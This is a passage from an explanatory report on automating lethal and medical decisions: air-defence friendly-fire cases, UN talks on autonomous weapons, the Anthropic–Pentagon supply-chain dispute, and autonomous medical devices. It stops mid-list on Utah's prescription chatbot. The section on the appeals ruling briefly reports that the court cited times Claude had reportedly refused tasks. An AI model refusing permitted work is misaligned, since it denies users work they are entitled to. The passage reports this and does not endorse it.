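The British board of inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the computer had applied its criteria correctly. But the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent matched them. The aircraft also failed to answer the IFF query. The board thought the aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, so the crew did not know.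 The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded it.

The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, by which it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and its only contact was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the operators lacked wider information that might have helped them identify the Tornado. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course. They still complied with the rules of engagement.

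The board's recommendations included research into the IFF failures and closer coordination between flight planners and those who ran operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures would help a battery to recognise a friendly aircraft, but the US Army was responsible for correcting the criteria and the firing doctrine.

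After the Tornado shootdown, American commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Hawley recounts that they kept the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

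The two errors had different causes. In the Tornado case, the machine applied a bad rule that people had written. In the F/A-18 case, the machine registered a missile that did not exist, and an order given for another purpose had the effect of removing a safeguard that commanders had created. The operators could in principle have prevented all three deaths from the console, but they had little reason to think they should.

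The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight successfully and one probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and about 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even a tiny error rate is enough to kill someone. The two mistakes were rare relative to the number of observations, but by Hawley's count they were two of only eleven engagements.

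The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as exercises had already shown. The different air defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended repairing the IFF system, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control, which it said would require new software, displays and training.

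### The Vincennes in 1988

When people identify aircraft themselves, they can make fatal mistakes, as the crew of the cruiser Vincennes did on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, but the ship's tapes show that it climbed continuously, stayed in its assigned air corridor and transmitted a civilian IFF code. The crew fired two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed some 290 people.

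The investigators found that several people had contributed to the belief. An operator picked up a military IFF signal, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. His equipment picked up signals from a fixed distance unless he manually adjusted the range to follow the target. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the contact was descending and gaining speed. The captain's air defence adviser passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown that it was climbing. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and the ship's large screens, which could not display altitude in real time.

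Medical experts consulted by the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress who expect an attack may reject data that do not fit it. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy historian's account (Cox, 2018), gives the computer a larger role. The captain asked about the contact by its original track number, but the computer had since given the airliner another number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending towards a carrier. He was told that the contact was descending, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner. The renumbering explains that exchange better than it explains the petty officer's repeated reports, since the investigators believed that his own display showed the airliner climbing.

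The reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was close, heading straight for the ship and ignoring warnings. He concluded that the captain had acted reasonably and that Aegis had performed as designed.

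Automatic firing would not necessarily have saved the airliner, even though Aegis had the correct altitude data and the crew got the altitude wrong. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and US guidance in the Gulf told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An automatic rule to fire on such tracks when they closed in and ignored warnings would also have destroyed the airliner, unless the rule required the aircraft to be descending as well.

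A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had a less advanced radar, but its captain correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. Cox writes that the captain did not pass this on because he assumed Vincennes had better information. There was therefore an independent human check, but it did not reach the captain of Vincennes because of confidence in that ship's technology.

Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screens whether a contact was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports plans to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests, with no disciplinary action. Changing the screens addresses a cause outside the individual operator. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that militaries often buy confusing interfaces because they hear from operators only during final testing, when it is too late to change the basic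 design. A screen without altitude and a Patriot switch that turns "get ready" into "fire" are both consistent with this explanation.

### The case for supervised automatic defence

States accept automatic fire here partly because of the arithmetic in the first row of the table. If a ship's crew must approve a shot within six seconds, they may die while the system waits for them. Four conditions make the risk of letting it fire easier to accept:

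- The targets are objects. A missile has nobody aboard, so a mistaken shot at one wastes an interceptor and kills no one.
- The area is bounded. A ship or base defends the space around itself, and its crew can try to learn who else is in it.
- The purpose is defensive. The system responds to something already approaching.
- A supervisor can hold fire.

US policy gives these conditions legal weight, since Directive 3000.09 exempts many supervised defensive systems from the senior review required for other autonomous weapons.

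The first three conditions depend on the classification being correct. The Patriot operators believed they were firing at an unoccupied object in self-defence, but the object on their radar was a Tornado. Vincennes was also defending itself, although Cox notes that it had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters. A bounded area can still contain civilian aircraft, and Crowe pointed out that civilian air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf. A wrong classification therefore removes most of the justification at once and leaves the supervisor as the only safeguard.

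Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, considers a last-moment override the least reliable safeguard in combat. He would have people set the balance between missed threats and wrongful attacks in advance, then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. He doubts that one stressed operator would do better than a well-trained model in a situation too unusual for the model. The Tornado case supports him on design, because narrower criteria would have protected the aircraft without anyone having to react quickly. But his argument against overrides depends on the operator knowing no more than the machine. The captain of Sides reached a better answer than the crew of Vincennes, and a battery crew connected to headquarters might have known that a Tornado was returning to base. An override is worth keeping where the supervisor has a separate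 source of information, which has to be arranged before the attack.

### Crowded skies and drone swarms

Recent combat has tested these conditions harder than the fighting in the Gulf did in 1988. In December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired on them. They shot down one, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". It also found failures in the ship's IFF equipment and data link, and the sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was down. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was protecting.

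Human approval therefore did not correct for bad identification. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders outside the ship saw the danger too late to prevent the shootdown by using it. Some of the faults were already in the equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem extended across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

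On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter, and so a human pilot, although Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti "air defenses", which might suggest a ground battery. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that Iranian pilots said on state television that their own intrusion had caused the confusion, a claim they had an obvious interest in making. As long as the suspected shooter is a person, the case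 cannot be used as evidence against automatic fire.

Drone swarms, however, can take away the time that the drones' low speed provides. A single propeller drone in the table leaves an operator about eight minutes. If a hundred arrive together and one operator has to approve each shot, that is less than five seconds per drone. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, treats Chinese drone attacks as the future threat that American forces must prepare for.

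A commander could instead approve fire against everything below a certain speed and height inside a marked area for the next ten minutes. Santoro favours this kind of advance control, and it would keep automatic fire away from fast jets such as those that Gettysburg engaged. It would not protect a friendly drone or a slow helicopter that strayed into the area. The Defense Science Board's safe return corridors would help, provided flight planners know where the batteries are. The Tornado's flight planners had not taken the batteries' positions into account, and its crew were following the published procedure when the missile hit.

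## Weapons that choose human targets

Patriot and Aegis are designed to stop missiles and aircraft, and they have killed people by mistake. An autonomous weapon system for attacking ground forces could be designed to target people. Once someone activated it, it would select and strike them without further human intervention. Armies already use software for parts of this task in Gaza and Ukraine, though in different ways. Governments have disagreed for more than a decade about whether to write a treaty on such weapons.

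### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, places three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack.

| Duty | What the attacker must decide | What software would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the target is a fighter or a military object, rather than a civilian or a fighter who is wounded or surrendering | Whether a person is carrying a rifle or a tripod, and is fighting, fleeing or giving up |
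| Proportionality | Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage | How many civilians are nearby, and how much the target matters |
| Precautions | How to verify the target, limit the harm and call off the attack if the facts change | When to wait, look again or abort |

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, states that international humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines". Before launching an autonomous weapon, a commander must therefore have good reason to expect that its attacks will be lawful.

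A commander can sometimes judge before launch whether an attack would be lawful, for example by deciding that sinking any enemy warship in an empty stretch of sea during the next hour would be proportionate. This is much harder when the answer can change between launch and impact. A fighter who drops his rifle and raises his hands gains protection at once, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses it only while taking a direct part. If nobody is watching, the software has to interpret what these people are doing.

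Proportionality is another problem. A camera might count the people in a courtyard, but no measurement can determine how many of them it is acceptable to kill to destroy a mortar. A programmer could enter a number, but the weapon would then apply the same number to every courtyard.

### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point early in the war, it had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. Two of the officers said the Israeli army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

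According to the investigation, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. They knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army had found that error rate by manually checking several hundred names, and then approved wide use of the list.

The army rejected this account, saying it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful.

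No outside body has audited the system, the officers were anonymous, and the army has an obvious interest in defending its own version. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender did, but less over the review, because an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still complete it in 20 seconds. If the officers are right, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours. If the error rate held throughout, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed, and checking that a target was male would have removed few of them. The error rate also covers only membership of an armed group, not who else was in the building.

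Another Israeli system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), processes intelligence to build a bank of targets. ynet's *ברית מפתיעה*, an Israeli news analysis, notes that Habsora is officially classified as decision support, but argues that the line between a recommendation and an order to fire blurs as the time to respond shrinks. On paper, all these strikes had a human in the loop, but whether that person had meaningful control depends on what they could do in those 20 seconds.

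### Ukrainian drones that finish the flight alone

In Ukraine, the person typically chooses the target and the machine completes the attack. Small attack drones depend on a radio link, which jamming or the terrain often cuts in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance is software on the drone that takes over for this stretch:

1. The pilot flies towards the target and finds it on the video feed.
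2. The pilot marks it, and the software locks on to its appearance.
3. The software steers to keep the target in the centre of the picture, even if the link fails.
4. The drone hits it and explodes.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her estimate is based on wartime practice, not a controlled trial, but it explains why both armies want the technology.

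Here a person judges, at the second step, whether the target is military or civilian. If the link is lost, that person can no longer call off the attack if the target surrenders or a child runs into the street. A gunner cannot recall an artillery shell either, so a few seconds of homing remove no more control than ordinary artillery does. More control is lost the longer the weapon flies unsupervised, and also if the software is allowed to look for a new target when it loses the first, or if the lock can slip from a soldier to the person beside him.

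A drone with a camera and a processor could run software that recognises people and picks one as a target. It might look the same as a drone without that software, and an inspector could not tell them apart without examining the code. УНІАН's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that relays findings by the Washington Post, mentions a race between Ukraine and Russia to build systems that combine surveillance, analysis and strikes. Such systems could leave a person with only formal control.

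### Could machines discriminate better than soldiers?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot to save his own life, whereas a robot can wait, since nobody dies if it is destroyed. Robots feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and they could combine data from more sensors than a person can follow. They could also record what the soldiers around them do.

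Evidence about soldiers gives this argument some support. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging property. The survey shows how far people fall short, but it did not compare them with machines. Arkin himself treats the superiority of machines as a hypothesis to test, and has supported a moratorium on deployment in the meantime.

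His point about self-preservation is weaker than it seems, because the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger and able to wait. The argument therefore supports removing soldiers from the battlefield, but it supports removing them from the decision only where jamming makes remote control impossible. Moreover, a small drone can wait only minutes before its battery runs out.

A second difficulty is statistical. Let *p* be the share of people in an area who are fighters, *s* the share of fighters that the software recognises, and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly marks as fighters. Then:

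share of marked people who really are fighters = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose the software recognises 95% of fighters and wrongly marks 1% of civilians. On a front line where half the people are fighters, about 1% of those it marks are civilians. In a city where 2% of people are fighters, about 34% of those it marks are civilians. Software that discriminates well between fighters and civilians on the front line would therefore be disastrous in the city, so a commander can learn very little from a single accuracy figure.

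The same mathematics applies to soldiers, but they seldom screen a whole city, and their mistakes differ from one person to the next. Thousands of weapons running one program would repeat the same mistake. Enemies could also learn which traits the software classifies as civilian and imitate them.

Armies do not appear to have published any field trial in which software distinguished fighters from civilians under combat conditions. Such a trial would be hard to run because investigators often cannot establish who was a fighter, even after a strike. In the defibrillator trial, by contrast, specialists could label every heart rhythm. Machines may well already be better than people at recognising a warship or a radar, but there is little evidence so far that they are better at telling fighters from civilians on foot.

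### The UN definition of September 2026

The UN's expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. According to a UN transcript of a later meeting, the group's chair said it had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, gives the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system: a combination of one or more weapons with technological components "operating together". The system is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

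The phrase "capable of" bases the test on what a weapon could do, regardless of how its crew uses it. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode would arguably qualify, because its crew could switch it to automatic. Sari points out that, read literally, the phrase might also cover individual sensors or computers that could contribute to targeting. States might then have to give these components the legal review that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

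The phrase "operating together" replaced earlier wording about "functionally integrated" components. Under the old wording, a component counted as part of the weapon only if it had a meaningful link to it. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, so the combination that counts as the weapon could change from one strike to the next.

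"Without intervention" leaves open how much a person must do, and when. The December 2025 draft specified that a system still met the definition if an operator had set the parameters for its targets. On that reading, a drone that hunts for soldiers within a marked area would meet it. A Ukrainian drone homing on a target its pilot has marked probably would not, because the pilot identified and selected the target. A strike on a person named by Lavender would not meet it either, because an officer approved the strike. The definition therefore excludes the reported case with the least human judgement, because it covers whether a person intervened but not how well.

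### What the drafters removed

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in July 2026 the draft report still required lethal autonomous weapons systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable (so that investigators can reconstruct what happened) and explainable (so that people can understand why). The final report contains none of these requirements. Human Rights Watch lists other cuts: references to design and development, a reference to ethical considerations, and the application of international law beyond international humanitarian law. The last cut includes human rights law, which governs police use of force.

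The Washington Post also reported, according to УНІАН, that negotiators dropped a clause under which a person would have checked targets identified by AI before a strike. American and Russian officials reportedly pressed their changes for about 15 hours behind closed doors. Their delegations had around ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

The four standards were not long settled, as none of them appears in the December 2025 draft. That draft asked instead for testing and for effects that those responsible could "adequately" anticipate and control. Explainability would also have been hard to meet, since engineers often cannot say why a neural network classified an image as it did. A strict explainability requirement might have ruled out much of the image recognition that drones now use. Predictability and reliability are more ordinary demands, which armies already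 make of their shells. Without those two in the text, a government can more easily claim, without showing anyone its test results, that it knows what a weapon will do.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC urged states to treat the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations, but it wanted a future treaty to go further by banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting the rest.

The first ban covers weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. The second covers weapons aimed at people, including any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. All other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A bus would not qualify, because it may carry troops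 in the morning and commuters in the afternoon.

The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban on weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups could also acquire or modify them.

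The proposal would let a machine destroy a tank with its crew inside but forbid it to fire at a soldier standing next to the tank. Objections based on dignity can't easily justify that difference, since the same process would kill the crew and the soldier. Reliability justifies it better, because software can recognise a tank more easily than it can tell a fighter from a civilian, and a tank crew can rarely surrender without being noticed.

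The treaty would disadvantage armies that face infantry assaults under heavy jamming, especially if their enemy stayed outside it. They could still mark a soldier by hand and let the drone home in, but they would give up drones that search for soldiers on their own. Those drones also have the weakest evidence that they can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

### The November review conference

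Supporters of a treaty arrived at the CCW's review conference in Geneva on 16 November with the backing of most of the convention's members. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had backed negotiations on binding rules by September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states supported a call in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement carried by the Turkish broadcaster News. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that more than 100 countries favoured a new treaty, and lists Ukraine among those that supported a protocol or would accept one.

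Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, aiming for a legally binding protocol by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal was weakened. His account is detailed but partisan, as he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Friday the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and by two in the morning just an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate",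 and its head of delegation reportedly claimed he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both were removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Both opponents favour national guidelines over binding international rules, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported in September. Washington had also sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement. The two governments have long maintained that existing IHL is enough, and American diplomats had already objected at the General Assembly to global governance of military AI. The position is coherent, since IHL forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, but it leaves each government to decide, usually in secret, whether its own machines comply. The two countries are also among the leading developers of these weapons, and critics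 quoted by the Los Angeles Times see that as the real motive for their opposition.

An expert group will develop the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal status, and it could still recommend a binding protocol. A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The same two governments can also block that step. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must look outside the CCW, as supporters of the 1997 mine ban did. Russia and the United States would probably not join such a treaty, so it would not bind the armies that prompted it.

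### Directive 3000.09

The US government prefers a national rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, to a treaty. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't fix a level, because officials want the level to vary with the weapon and the setting. People can meet this standard by making informed decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

Besides the realistic tests, an autonomous weapon must pass a legal review and two senior reviews. Before development, it must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

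Senior reviews are not required for semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defensive systems, or systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. None of these exceptions covers a weapon that selects people by itself, so such a weapon must go through the full process. The senior reviews can be waived for urgent military need, but the legal review cannot. The table compares this approach with the UN definition and the Red Cross proposal, as interpreted above.

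| | Target list that an officer approves | Drone homing on a target its pilot marked | Drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN definition | Outside | Probably outside | Covered |
| Red Cross proposal | Outside | Probably outside | Banned |
| Directive 3000.09 | No senior review | No senior review | Allowed after senior review |

The directive is stricter than its critics sometimes imply, because it names the people who must sign. But it is only a policy, so a president can have it rewritten. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published one by the end of September, according to УНІАН.

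### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI supplier has also tried to limit autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The company refused to drop its limits in February 2026, and in March the government designated it a supply chain risk, which allows officials to bar contractors from using its products.

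Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. The prohibition is therefore conditional, and better evidence could lift it.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the terms. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, complained on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, although weapons developers make up much of the military's supply chain. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted article. He described broader restrictions than the two that other accounts attribute to the company.

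American forces had already used Claude to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to the Washington Post report relayed by УНІАН. If people approved those strikes, this was decision support, which falls outside both Anthropic's exclusion and the UN definition.

Each side has a reasonable point about who should decide. Officials, unlike a company, answer to Congress and voters for how they fight. But Anthropic knows its model's failures better than its customers do, and an engineer who thinks a component is unfit for a weapon would normally be expected to say so. The software may also not be good enough for a purpose even if that purpose is lawful.

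The courts have ruled on narrower questions and reached opposite results, because the government had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

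Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the appeals court's reasoning. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment, but the majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited times the model had reportedly refused tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The judges rejected the argument that a designation requires malice.

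Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, contractors that use Claude in government work risk breaching their contracts.

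## Diagnosis, prescribing and refusal of care

Medical regulators have let some devices act alone for decades, although an error can kill the patient. They permit this for one kind of decision at a time. In California, for instance, an insurer's software may approve payment for an operation but may not refuse it on medical grounds. The table starts with the decisions closest to a simple measurement.

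| What the machine decides | Example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| A shock | Implanted defibrillator | Set the heart rate at which it acts |
| A dose | Closed-loop insulin pump | Announce meals, switch it off if necessary |
| A diagnosis | Eye screening in diabetes | Take the photographs, treat those it refers |
| How many people read a scan | Swedish mammography trial | Read every scan at least once |
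| A prescription | Utah's renewal pilot | Review early cases, later only a sample |
| A refusal to pay | Insurers' claims software | Make the refusal themselves, in several US states |

### Shocks and insulin doses

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) works without a rescuer, whereas a portable defibrillator needs someone to attach the pads. The ICD sits under the skin, with a wire into the heart. It measures the intervals between heartbeats, compares their rate and pattern with limits that a cardiologist has programmed, and paces or shocks the heart if a dangerous rhythm persists. The patient may lose consciousness within seconds, so nobody could approve the shock in time.

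Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) sometimes treat a racing heart that poses no danger. The MADIT-RIT trial (Moss et al., 2012) compared different ICD settings in 1,500 patients. Under the conventional settings, the device treated rhythms from 170 beats a minute. In another group it treated only rhythms of at least 200, and those patients had a 79% lower risk of unnecessary treatment and a 55% lower risk of death. The second figure is imprecise because few patients died. Cardiologists had made the device safer by changing its rule, without anyone having to approve individual shocks.

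Closed-loop insulin pumps treat type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost none of the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages organs over the years, and too much can leave a person unconscious within hours. The pump works in a cycle:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes.
2. Software predicts the level half an hour ahead.
3. The pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin.
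4. The next readings show the effect, and the software adjusts again.

One widely used system, Tandem's Control-IQ, can also give an extra dose if it predicts a level above 180 milligrams per decilitre. Before subtracting insulin still active from earlier doses, it calculates:

extra dose = 0.6 × (predicted glucose − 110) ÷ *F*

Here *F* is how much one unit of insulin lowers that patient's glucose. If *F* is 50 and predicted glucose is 230, a full correction would be 2.4 units. The pump gives 1.44 units and waits at least an hour before giving another extra dose.

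Brown and colleagues tested this system in a six-month trial of 168 patients, published in 2019. Patients using the loop increased their time in the healthy glucose range from 61% to 71%. In the comparison group, which had a sensor and a pump but no loop connecting them, the figure stayed at 59%.

Delegating insulin dosing to a machine is easy to accept because the patient would otherwise face up to 288 small decisions a day, many while asleep. Each dose is limited, and the next sensor reading usually exposes a mistake. This protection fails if the sensor reads too high, because the pump may then keep adding insulin that nobody can remove. Most systems also need the patient to report meals because the sensor registers their effect too late.

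### A diagnosis without a doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness but is treatable if found early. The software examines photographs of both eyes and either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

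Abràmoff and colleagues ran the approval trial at ten primary care sites, with 900 diabetic patients who had no known retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after a few hours of training. A specialist reading centre graded the same eyes independently, using wider photographs and a scan of the retina's depth. Among the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software identified 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The published paper gives 87.2% and 90.7% after adjusting for how the trial recruited patients. Both pairs exceed the minimums the researchers had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

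At these rates, in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, about half of those referred would not have it, and about 1.5% of those cleared would have it. An unnecessary eye examination does little harm. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough for next year's test to catch it. Many diabetic patients also skip the specialist examination that the software replaces, so without the software they would often not be tested at all.

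The primary care doctor who orders the test cannot check the result, so it would be unfair to hold that doctor responsible for a wrong one. The manufacturer accepted liability for its software's diagnoses and bought malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the same principle in a 2019 policy, which asks developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The policy doesn't bind courts, and a clinic would still be responsible for bad photographs or a referral it failed to send.

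### How many people look at a mammogram

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this practice or to screening in which software first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

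Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm, so these early results did not show whether the extra cancers mattered. For the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers, Lång and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between two screening rounds that the first may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The 12% difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show only that the new method was not substantially worse, and they did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

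The trial cannot separate the effect of assigning readers from that of marking suspicious areas. It also does not show that radiologists would keep their skills after years of relying on the marks. Still, it is strong evidence for giving the software a limited role, in which it decides where to save human effort but never closes a case alone.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah began a bolder experiment in January 2026. A chatbot from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for $4, and the state has suspended the rules that reserve this work for licensed professionals. The terms stand in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. The software follows these steps:

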